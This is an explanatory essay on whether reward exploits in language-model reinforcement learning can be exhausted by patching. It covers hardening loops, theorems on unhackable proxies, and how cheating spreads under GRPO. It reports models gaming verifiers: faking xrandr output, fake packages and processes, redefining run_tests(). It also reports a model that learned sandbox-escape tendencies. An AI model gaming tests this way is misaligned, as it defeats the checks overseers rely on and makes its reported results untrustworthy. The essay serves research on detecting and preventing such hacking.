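# Whether the supply of reward exploits in AI training is finite

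## What a reward exploit is and what it would mean to run out of them

A reward exploit is a way for an AI model in training to earn its score without doing the task the score should measure. Exploits turn up in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method developers use to teach language models to write software and operate computers. When developers notice one, they usually fix the flaw that allowed it and train again. It is an open question whether a training setup has a limited supply of flaws that repeated fixes would eventually exhaust. The answer depends a good deal on what one counts and on what "limited" means.

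### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the *reward* that rates the result, and changes so that highly rated actions become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behavior, gives the example of a household robot that gains points for putting a mug in the sink and loses points for breaking it. The model in training is called the *policy*. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text, some of which are commands that a computer carries out.

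A policy trains in *environments*, each of which is one training task together with its instructions, workspace, tools and grader. The *verifier* is the part that computes the reward, and in programming tasks it is usually a suite of automatic tests. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. The *training distribution* is the collection of environments the developer draws tasks from.

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released more than 4,500 command-line environments, in which a user controls the computer by typing text instructions. A language model wrote the tasks from material such as answered questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Every environment has a test suite and a reference solution. The reward is the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them, so a rollout earns 0.75 for passing six of eight tests and 1.2 for passing all eight.

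Training then compares rollouts with one another. Shen and colleagues used a method that also appears in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the actions in a rollout more probable if its score is positive and less probable if its score is negative. Suppose three of sixteen rollouts pass a task that gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The average is 3/16, so each of the three scores about +0.81 and each of the other thirteen about −0.19. A rollout that passed by cheating also scores +0.81, because the formula uses only the rewards.

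The *true reward* is what the designer wants from the policy, and the *proxy reward* is the verifier's imperfect measure of it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that in software repair the real objective is a correct fix, which passing the hidden tests approximates. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose proxy is the amount of visible clutter, which it can lower by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. An *exploit* is any way to earn the proxy reward without doing the intended task.

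### A display that nobody installed

In task 1219 of SETA, a server that runs browser tests has to capture screenshots at 1920×1080, 1280×720 and 800×600. Because the server has no screen, the policy must install a dummy driver for X11, a window system common on Linux, and configure it so that the xrandr utility reports all three resolutions.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, show three ways in which agents (language models that act through tools) passed the tests without setting up any display. The researchers had told the agents to look for shortcuts but had not shown them the verifier's code. One way was to build non-functional installation packages named after the required driver and utilities, which the system's package manager then listed as installed. Another was to start a dummy process with the name and settings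 of an X11 server, and to write marker files so that the startup script seemed to succeed. The most direct was to replace xrandr itself with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

Each trick needs its own repair. For this task, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a check that xrandr is the genuine program. That check stops the fake binary, but the fake packages and the fake process still work.

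Ordinary quality checks can easily miss tasks that an agent can pass by cheating. Shen and colleagues require that all tests fail when the agent does nothing and that all tests pass when the reference solution runs, but neither check shows whether an agent could pass by faking the work. They also had a model examine the tasks that every rollout failed, and discarded 94 of them as badly designed, but that review excludes any task that rollouts pass by cheating.

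### Patching and retraining

*SimHack* (2026) describes the usual practice as a loop in which researchers spot cheating in the rollouts, intervene to prevent it, and watch for new cheating. *Hardening* means changing an environment so that known or expected exploits no longer earn reward.

Xiaomi's routine for software tasks is a fairly complete example. The engineers first deleted leftovers that could give away the answer, such as build logs and later entries in the version history, and cut the workspaces off from the network. Then they ran a dedicated "hack agent" on the environments, and it found many exploits that the cleanup had missed. They patched those, ran the agent again, found more, and repeated the process until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. They continued auditing during training because a changing policy may discover shortcuts that the screening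 missed. A grading model set the reward of confirmed cheats to zero, and according to *MiMo-V2.6* their share stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout. That figure includes only the cheating that the auditors and their tools recognized.

Sometimes a model learns an exploit before anyone fixes the flaw that allows it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. A model in training had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

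If the supply of exploits is finite, each patch leaves fewer to find. Otherwise, developers must keep patching for as long as training continues, and they need another way to limit the harm from exploits still open at any given time. That harm can be considerable. Anthropic found that environments with exploits contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with known exploits, the model showed a tendency, in simulations, to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems.

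### What to count

Task 1219 has three exploits, or one, or as many as anyone cares to generate.

The last answer counts single cheating attempts. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 successful attempts from 331 environments, 241 of which came from SETA. Such a total mostly measures how long the researchers searched, because another day of attacks on the same environments would raise it even if it revealed no new flaw. Zhong and colleagues use "exploit" for a single successful hack, whereas Zeng and colleagues, largely the same people a few months later, use it for the mechanism that bypasses the verifier. The number of hackable environments also differs between accounts of these 3,632 rollouts, from 331 to 323 to 409, and nearly all of the change is in a family of overlapping benchmarks outside SETA.

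The other extreme is to count broad classes of flaw. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten benchmarks (collections of tasks for testing models) and sorted 219 distinct flaws into eight classes. One class covers graders that depend on output the agent can influence. All three tricks in task 1219 fit it, because the agent could edit the package list, the process list and the output of xrandr, so the task has one exploit by this count. But a short list of classes is weak evidence that the supply of exploits is small. One of the eight classes is "evaluation logic gaps", which could cover any number of mistakes that nobody has made yet. A single case can also fit several classes. Bercovich and colleagues use eleven categories, and their rollouts have an average of about 1.8 labels each.

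The *exploit mechanism* lies between these and is the underlying flaw that many particular exploits share. A workable test is whether one repair stops them all. A script that prints the three resolutions and a compiled program that prints them are two cheats with one mechanism, because checking that xrandr is authentic stops both. That check does not stop the fake packages, so they belong to another mechanism. Mechanisms correspond to a developer's repair work, and a claim about running out of exploits makes most sense as a claim about mechanisms. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of a large training run, also groups its problems by mechanism rather than by environment.

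Counting exploits by mechanism also has problems. Mechanisms differ greatly in how many tasks they affect. Most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues found affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. On SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, a nine-line file that the testing tool loads automatically can rewrite the result of every test. If exploits are distinguished by the repair that fixes them, the count also depends on which repair the developer picks, because narrow patches can treat as several flaws what a thorough redesign would treat as one. Repair logs also include fixes for problems that aren't exploits. The *Avalon-M1* team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one run, despite earlier audits, but some of the problems it lists were ordinary bugs, such as tasks with empty problem statements.

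### Four claims in the word "finite"

The supply of exploits is finite in the weakest sense, because a bounded program has finitely many inputs. If a policy writes at most 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per rollout from a vocabulary of 100,000, it can produce about 100,000^10,000 = 10^50,000 texts, and the exploits are some subset of them. This limit has no practical use, since nobody can search or patch a set of that size.

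A more substantial claim is that a frozen environment, one where the instructions, tools and software versions stay fixed and only repairs change anything, has a limited number of exploit mechanisms. The claim would gain support if different kinds of attackers, including some stronger than the one that guided the repairs, kept searching and found only variants of known mechanisms, or nothing. Finding a continuing stream of mechanisms that needed new repairs would weaken it, especially if the repairs themselves had created the openings. One attacker's failure is weak evidence either way. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their repair procedure can patch only what its own attacking model discovers, and the same limit applies to the clean result of Xiaomi's hack agent.

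The supply of exploits can look endless or finite depending on whether we count individual loopholes or the mechanisms behind them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in simulated rule systems, including ones for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, while patches closed the loopholes they found. Over 100 rounds, the best scores leveled off early, but the models kept finding loopholes. Many of the later, lower-scoring attempts used the same exploit mechanism and only adapted it to the wording of the patches, so the number of loopholes could grow much faster than the number of mechanisms.

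A limited number of exploits does not mean that a developer can eliminate them all. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Ordinary deletion leaves the same observable state inside the container, the sealed-off workspace where the task runs. Even an otherwise flawless verifier cannot detect whether the agent skipped the overwriting if it can only inspect the container.

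A developer with a budget may be satisfied if new discoveries become rare at a search effort it can afford. *Depletion* is a fall in the rate of new discoveries, at constant search effort, because fewer flaws remain. A limited stock of flaws could still yield new mechanisms at full pace for years if it contained a million of them. New discoveries could also be rare when the stock is unlimited, if most of the flaws are so obscure that searchers almost never find them. Evidence for depletion would be a fall in the number of new mechanisms found per thousand attacks while the attacker, its instructions and its budget stay the same. A flat rate would count against it. So would a fall that reverses as soon as a better attacker arrives, because the fall would then have come from the old attacker's limitations rather than a shortage of flaws.

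"Affordable" also needs a standard, and the natural one is the training run. Xiaomi's run drew 1,568 tasks at each step and made 16 rollouts of each, or about 25,000 attempts per step, any of which could find a flaw that a modest audit had missed. The model also gets better at finding flaws as it trains. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking, the common name for such cheating, becomes harder as models advance. This is a developer's impression, not a measured rate of discovery, but it is a reason to distrust a decline in new exploits that was measured with an older model.

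The most demanding claim is that a training distribution eventually becomes free of exploits even as it keeps changing. Developers usually do keep changing their environments. Shen and colleagues, for example, produced 1,312 of their environments with a procedure that adapts tasks to the current policy, making easy ones harder and hard ones easier. If the policy passed a task by cheating, the procedure would classify the task as easy and produce a harder version, whose tests might have new flaws. The claim therefore depends on whether repair removes flaws faster than new environments add them. Evidence for it would be a falling number of flaws per new environment and a backlog that shrinks while developers are still adding environments. A backlog that shrinks only when additions stop would be evidence against it.

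Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 resembles the unfavorable case. The company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flaws began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, so the figure includes ordinary faults as well as exploits. The rebuilt process requires every repaired environment to pass certification again before it returns to training. This evidence comes from one company in one season. It shows that repair can fall behind, but not whether the new process can keep up once the company resumes adding environments.

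## What the theorems on unhackable rewards say about patching

Developers could stop looking for flaws in a proxy reward if they could repair it so thoroughly that raising it never lowered the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed that, for the kinds of policy that training produces, such a proxy must either rank every policy as the true reward does or score them all equally. This is partly bad news for patching, but the result depends on a very strict definition of an unhackable proxy and doesn't establish how many flaws there are to patch.

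### Opposite rankings

The definition compares how two rewards rank policies. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some pair, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the two rewards are *unhackable*. This definition allows ties, so a proxy may give two policies the same value even though one is better under the true reward.

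Two kinds of unhackable pair are easy to find. In the first, one reward is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value and so cannot reverse the other reward's ranking of any two policies. In the second, the rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies identically. A developer would like something in between, a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never reverses its ranking.

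The proofs depend on a policy's *visit counts*, which are the average number of times it takes each action in each situation, usually with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward times the visit count. If a policy takes a 3-point action twice per attempt on average and a −1-point action 0.5 times, its value is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5.5. Value is therefore linear in the reward. For a fixed reward, it is also linear in the visit counts, so a policy whose visit counts are halfway between those of two others has a value halfway between theirs.

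### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the designer asks only for a clean attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0 on the proxy but 2 on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

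The designer patches it by adding the bedroom, so that the proxy becomes [1, 1, 0]. Each of the eight deterministic policies either always or never cleans a given room. If two of them get different scores from the new proxy, the scores differ by at least one point. The kitchen, the only room still missing from the proxy, is worth one point, so it can cancel the difference but not reverse it. The patched proxy is therefore unhackable on these eight policies.

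If the robot can clean each room with some probability, the proxy and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders, because the policies can now differ on the proxy by much less than the kitchen is worth. A policy with probabilities (0.6, 0.5, 0) earns 1.1 on both rewards, while one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) earns 1.0 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. This happens even if the only settings are never, half the time and always. For example, (1, 0.5, 0) earns 1.5 on both rewards, while (0.5, 0.5, 1) earns 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

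The patch worked only on the small set of policies. Language models belong with the larger set, because training adjusts the probabilities of their actions gradually.

### Why a partial repair is never enough

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes the example. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, roughly a region where the action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they must be equivalent on it. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, but nothing about how actions lead from one situation to another.

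The proof is geometric. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts, so an open set of policies fills a solid region. Value is linear in these counts, so all points with the same value under a given reward lie on a flat sheet. Through any policy inside the region, each of the two rewards has one such sheet. If the sheets cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where one reward's value is higher than at that policy and the other's is lower. Because the region is solid, some real policy lies in the wedge, and the rewards are hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, the sheets must coincide, so the rewards rank policies in either the same order or exactly reverse order. Reverse order is also hackable, so the order must be the same. Linearity extends this result from the region to the whole set of policies.

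Considering only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this result, because both sets still contain an open set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way that also covers errors in how a simulated environment behaves. The proof considers which small changes to a policy's action probabilities raise its value in the simulation and which raise its value in the real environment. Unless the two directions always agree, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. So if a training workspace imitates a real computer imperfectly, some pair of policies will rank in opposite order on the two, even with a flawless grader, unless all policies rank the same on both or are equally good on one of them.

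If each complete rollout is treated as a single action, with a true reward of 1 if it does the task and 0 if it doesn't, a pass/fail verifier is unhackable only if it grades every possible rollout correctly or gives them all the same grade. In task 1219, a script that prints three screen resolutions can stand in for a working display. If the script always passes and an honest installation succeeds, and passes, 95% of the time, a policy that always cheats gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the honest policy averages 0.95 on both.

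Wrongly failing a correct solution has the same effect. If the tests reject one unusual but correct solution, a policy that always produces it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A policy that solves the task in the ordinary way one time in ten earns 0.1 on both. The second policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, although neither policy cheats.

So a patch to the reward makes it unhackable only if it removes the last error. Developers can also change what the policy can do. If the robot's owner locks the kitchen, no remaining policy can clean it, so [1, 1, 0] agrees perfectly with the true reward, but the kitchen stays dirty. Xiaomi's engineers did something similar when they cut their workspaces off from the network. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, if one optimizes a reward at all, preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the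 possible policies or controlling the optimization.

### Finite sets and a correction

Theorem 1 does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight deterministic ones. For these, Theorem 2 guarantees that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. We can find one by moving gradually from the true reward R toward −R, which reverses every ranking. Before any pair of policies can switch places, some pair must become tied. The reward at that first tie contradicts none of R's strict rankings, but it gives equal value to two policies that R ranks differently.

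The argument works only if the path avoids trivial rewards, which tie all policies at once. Skalse and colleagues originally required just two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and A is better under the true reward. Every proxy then either ranks A higher and is equivalent to the true reward, ranks B higher and is hackable, or ties them and is trivial.

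The same problem arises with any number of policies if their visit counts are collinear (all on one line). Every reward then ranks the policies in order along the line, in reverse order, or as equal. The trivial rewards separate R from −R, so every path between them must pass through a trivial reward. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the visit counts not be collinear. Under that condition, the trivial rewards take up at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space, so a path can go around them. The correction is minor and doesn't affect the robot example, because its eight policies sit at the corners of a cube.

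Theorem 2 is not much use to someone patching a verifier. Its construction starts from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have, and its guarantee covers only policies in the finite set. Any model on a computer has only finitely many policies, because the computer stores its weights with limited precision. But a fine enough finite set will contain a reversed pair for any proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, and in the robot example three settings per room were enough.

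### What this leaves open about the supply of exploits

I don't think Theorem 1 proves that exploits never run out, because it doesn't establish how many exploit mechanisms a hackable verifier has left, which could be one or a million. For example, the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward rank infinitely many pairs of the robot's policies in opposite order, but all these pairs come from one mechanism, the proxy's omission of the kitchen, and one more patch removes them all.

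The theorem also doesn't measure how much a patch improves a proxy. Suppose two robot policies are drawn at random, with every cleaning probability equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The attic-only proxy ranks them in the wrong order about 30% of the time and the patched proxy about 20%, but both count as hackable under the definition.

It also doesn't measure harm. The policies (0.6, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.11) are also in opposite order, but choosing the wrong one loses only 0.01 points of true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes a tolerance, so that a reversal counts only if both rewards, or both models of the world, disagree by more than some amount ε. This gives a usable limit for errors in a simulated environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the outcome probabilities are off by at most 1%, and ε is one point, no such reversal can occur with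 an effective planning horizon of up to 11 steps. A similar argument works for errors in the reward, but only if they are small everywhere, and a successful cheat on a pass/fail task is an error as large as the reward's whole range.

Finally, a reversed pair may never matter in training. The definition is symmetric, so it also covers behavior with a low proxy reward and a high true one. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half for every room and is trained on the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The attic and bedroom probabilities rise to 1, and the kitchen probability stays at one half. The true value rises from 1.5 to 2.5 without ever falling, even though the proxy is hackable.

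### Staying close to known behavior

Developers who give up on ranking every policy correctly can still get weaker guarantees. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the older definition too restrictive. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal across the behavior they have in mind. Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow as long as people drive normally.

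They therefore start from a *base policy* that represents ordinary behavior. A proxy is *r-correlated* if, over the situations and actions that the base policy visits, it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Their main theorem limits how badly this can go:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

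Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The last term contains the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. It grows very fast when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely did. The reasoning is that one part of the proxy follows the true reward and another doesn't, and the change in behavior limits how much the second part can contribute.

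Suppose the robot's base policy cleans each room half the time, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0] a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. A new policy with probabilities (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) gains 0.2 on the proxy. Its divergence from the base policy is about 0.08, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, and the actual gain is 0.2. Another policy, (0.6, 0.6, 0), makes the same gain on the proxy but never cleans the kitchen. Its divergence is much larger, about 1.16, so the theorem allows a true loss of up to 0.36, and the actual loss is 0.3.

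This suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Training on average speed alone lowered it to −57.38, because the automated cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway clear. Training with the best penalty gave −1.15, fairly close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward. However, the researchers chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually cannot do.

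The guarantee works by making exploits unattractive to learn, so it can hold even while the verifier still has many flaws. But it weakens quickly as the trained policy diverges from the base policy. Suppose the base policy tries an exploit in one of every 10,000 rollouts and training raises that to one in ten. The divergence is then about 100. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward has risen by more than 3.1 standard deviations. Legitimate skills that the base policy rarely shows incur the same penalty, and teaching such skills is often the purpose of the training. The theorem gives no guarantee for policies that do things the base policy never does.

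### Stopping early

Another option is to stop optimizing before raising the proxy starts to lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) describes when that happens. Each policy's visit counts are a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While the policy is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

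Suppose the robot's proxy also subtracts 0.1 points for cleaning the kitchen, perhaps to save battery, so that it becomes [1, 1, −0.1]. If all three probabilities start at one half, training moves the policy straight to (1, 1, 0.45), where the true value is 2.45. The attic and bedroom probabilities cannot go higher, so the proxy can now rise only if the robot cleans the kitchen less. Training therefore continues to (1, 1, 0), where the true value is 2.

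Karwowski and colleagues prove that training avoids this drop if it stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Here θ is an upper limit on the angle between the rewards, and the length leaves out any part of the reward that makes no difference between policies. In terms of the robot's cleaning probabilities, the angle is about 39 degrees and the threshold is about 0.90. The gain per unit of change is 1.42 on the first stretch and 0.1 along the face, so training stops at 2.45.

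In experiments on small artificial problems, optimizing the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall.

The stopping rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. This is a problem for patching because an undiscovered exploit could make the angle larger than the developer believes. Developers can estimate the angle by having experts judge the true reward directly, but the estimate's accuracy is limited by the behavior the experts see.

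### Repairing a reward round by round

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) has the result closest to ordinary patching. Its method keeps the designer's proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects judgments comparing this policy's *trajectories* (records of complete attempts) with those of a fixed *reference policy*, and refits the correction to all judgments so far. The fitting favors corrections that lower the reward for bad behavior over ones that raise the reward for good behavior.

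They prove that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof needs the following assumptions:

- Each round finds a policy that is optimal for the current corrected reward, and always compares it with the reference policy.
- Both policies have finitely many possible trajectories, and the judgments cover every pairing of a trajectory from one with a trajectory from the other.
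- The judgments contain no errors. They depend on *regret*, which is how far the actions in a trajectory fall short of the best available actions, and the method fits the reward on that same basis.
- The corrected reward agrees with every judgment collected so far.
- The extra terms that favor some corrections over others fade to zero as the rounds continue.
- All trajectories start from the same situation, which one can arrange without losing generality.

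If the policy has not changed, the data already contain every comparison between its trajectories and those of the reference policy. The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so its trajectories have no regret under that reward. Since the corrected reward matches all the judgments, none of those trajectories can be truly worse than any trajectory of the reference policy.

The theorem assumes that the policy converges and proves only that it then matches or beats the reference policy, which may itself be poor. The researchers add that the corrected and true rewards are then unhackable, but only on a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. This means only that the two rewards do not rank those policies in opposite order. The theorem does not cover a third policy, which further training can produce.

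Something like that happened in one of their experiments. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, using simulated judgments that, unlike those in the theorem, were noisy and based on reward. The trained policies beat the reference policy in all four. When the researchers then trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task it eventually deteriorated, so a repair that had worked for the amount of training used to make it failed with more training.

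Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a variant that explores more widely, switching to a more informative pair of policies when the usual comparison would provide too little information. Over T rounds, the total shortfall of the policies it tries, compared with the best possible policy, grows no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Repair therefore converges in terms of average performance, but the corrected reward may still be hackable.

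This result assumes that the sets of situations and actions are finite, and that the probability of a judgment favoring the better trajectory depends in a known way on the difference in true reward. Its most important assumption is that a trajectory's true reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance, with known limits on the size of the features and weights. The method then has to learn only a fixed number of weights, which limits from the start how the proxy can be wrong. For task 1219, the list of features would have to include whether xrandr is the genuine program before anyone had seen an agent replace it.

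## Exploits that exist and exploits a policy can reach

Replacing xrandr with a short script passes the tests of task 1219 whether or not any policy ever tries it. But training scores only the rollouts the policy produces, so it cannot reinforce an exploit that occurs in none of them. An environment can therefore contain many exploits that never affect the models trained on it. Only the *reachable exploits* matter in a particular run, meaning those the policy has a realistic chance of trying within the planned amount of training.

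### The chance of a first hit

Suppose a policy uses a certain exploit with probability p in each rollout, independently of the others. The chance that it does so at least once in N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The training run in *MiMo-V2.6* made 25,088 rollouts per step, or about 2.5 million over 100 steps. With that many rollouts, the policy has about a 92% chance of finding an exploit whose probability p per rollout is one in a million. The chance drops to 22% if p is one in 10 million and to 0.25% if p is one in a billion. A 95% chance takes about 3/p rollouts, so the one-in-a-billion exploit would need three billion rollouts, or roughly 120,000 steps. Xiaomi's published timeline covers 30 steps, which gives a 53% chance of finding the one-in-a-million exploit. An auditor who samples 1,000 rollouts from the same policy has a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

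Here p is an average over all training tasks. If a flaw affects one task in a thousand and the policy exploits it in one of every thousand rollouts on that task, p is one in a million. A mechanism that many environments share is thus much easier to reach than an equally obvious flaw in a single task, because a single task gets only 16 rollouts each time it comes up.

### How one success spreads

The training method described earlier, which compares each rollout with others on the same task, is called *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO). A common version, which *SimHack* imitates in its simulator, also divides by the spread of rewards in the group:

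score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

This gives rare successes a lot of weight. If one rollout in sixteen passes, it scores about +3.9 and each failure scores −0.26. If eight pass, each of them scores only +1.

Hard tasks are especially vulnerable for this reason. When all sixteen rollouts fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. If one rollout instead cheats successfully, it is the only one that training reinforces. If eight others succeed honestly, the cheat and the honest solutions each score about +0.9. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that shortcuts overtake genuine attempts earliest on hard software repositories, where valid solutions are scarce.

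Growth at a steady rate can still look sudden. Suppose a policy cheats in one rollout in 10,000, and each training step multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.2. The share of cheating rollouts reaches 1% after about 25 steps, 50% after 50 and 99% after 75. An auditor who reads ten rollouts per step will probably see no cheating in the first 25 steps, then see it spread to nearly every rollout over the next 50. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the AI company's models rose 20% on a software benchmark over a weekend of training, to about 64%, because the agent had learned to find reference solutions in the version history.

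Once an exploit is common, very little training makes it dominant. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a model that already cheated in 56.2% of its responses. After training on 320 responses, the model cheated in 97.8%, and its share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which injected biases into the reward, reward hacking often emerged more gradually, so the paper reports each onset as a range of steps. Onset times also differed substantially between biases. The model may change before the cheating rate does. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) argue in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that, before any cheating is visible, training on a proxy teaches a model to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the proxy will accept it.

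### A small model that almost never cheated

In one experiment, an exploit went from nearly absent to dominant in Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. The tasks were medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but a flaw in the environment let the model define that function itself. The model could therefore pass with a wrong answer by leaving the function empty.

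Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its responses. Training used 256 rollouts per step, so an attempt should have occurred in about one step out of five. Cheating rose sharply only after 80 to 100 steps, so most of the delay was probably the time training took to amplify cheating, not the wait for a first attempt. However, the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earned no reward. By the end of the 200 steps, the model cheated on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it gave a correct answer but also wrote its own test function.

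Training can raise p even if it never reinforces a successful cheat. In one variation, the researchers used a perfect detector to remove every rollout with a successful cheat before each update. Cheating still rose to 0.9%, because the model kept earning rewards for correct answers that included an unnecessary test function.

*SimHack* studied the same loophole, and another in which the model could hard-code answers to visible example tests, in 325 training runs. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. A higher cheating rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset, and repeated runs with identical settings differed. The order of the problems had a large effect. Training on easy problems first tended to bring the onset forward, possibly because it left the hard problems, which had few honest successes, for the end. Four better orderings,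 chosen with a simulator, delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings of the same flawed problems.

A rarer form of cheating can overtake a more common one during training. In the runs with visible example tests, faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

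### Prime Intellect's hidden words

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how the initial frequency of an exploit affects its discovery. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, for 100 steps with 128 responses per step. In the first experiment, the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, and the reward included a bonus for a particular word. The prompt did not mention the bonus.

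| Hidden word | Responses containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but never safe. This is mathematically right, since any p above zero eventually produces a hit. But the rarest word in the experiment was not very rare. At 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in 12,800 responses even if training never made it more common. An exploit with p of one in a million would have a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in the same number of responses. The starting frequencies are also rough, since all six are consistent with counts out of 640 responses, and the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

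A second experiment varied the difficulty of the visible task. The model wrote short texts that had to satisfy conditions such as using no commas or having exactly five sentences, and the hidden word was "silver". When the model had to satisfy every condition to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and half of its responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. When only the easiest condition counted, the model satisfied it from the start and took 47 steps to reach the same share of responses with "silver". It took 77 steps when the visible reward was an average over seven conditions, which the model could gradually improve.

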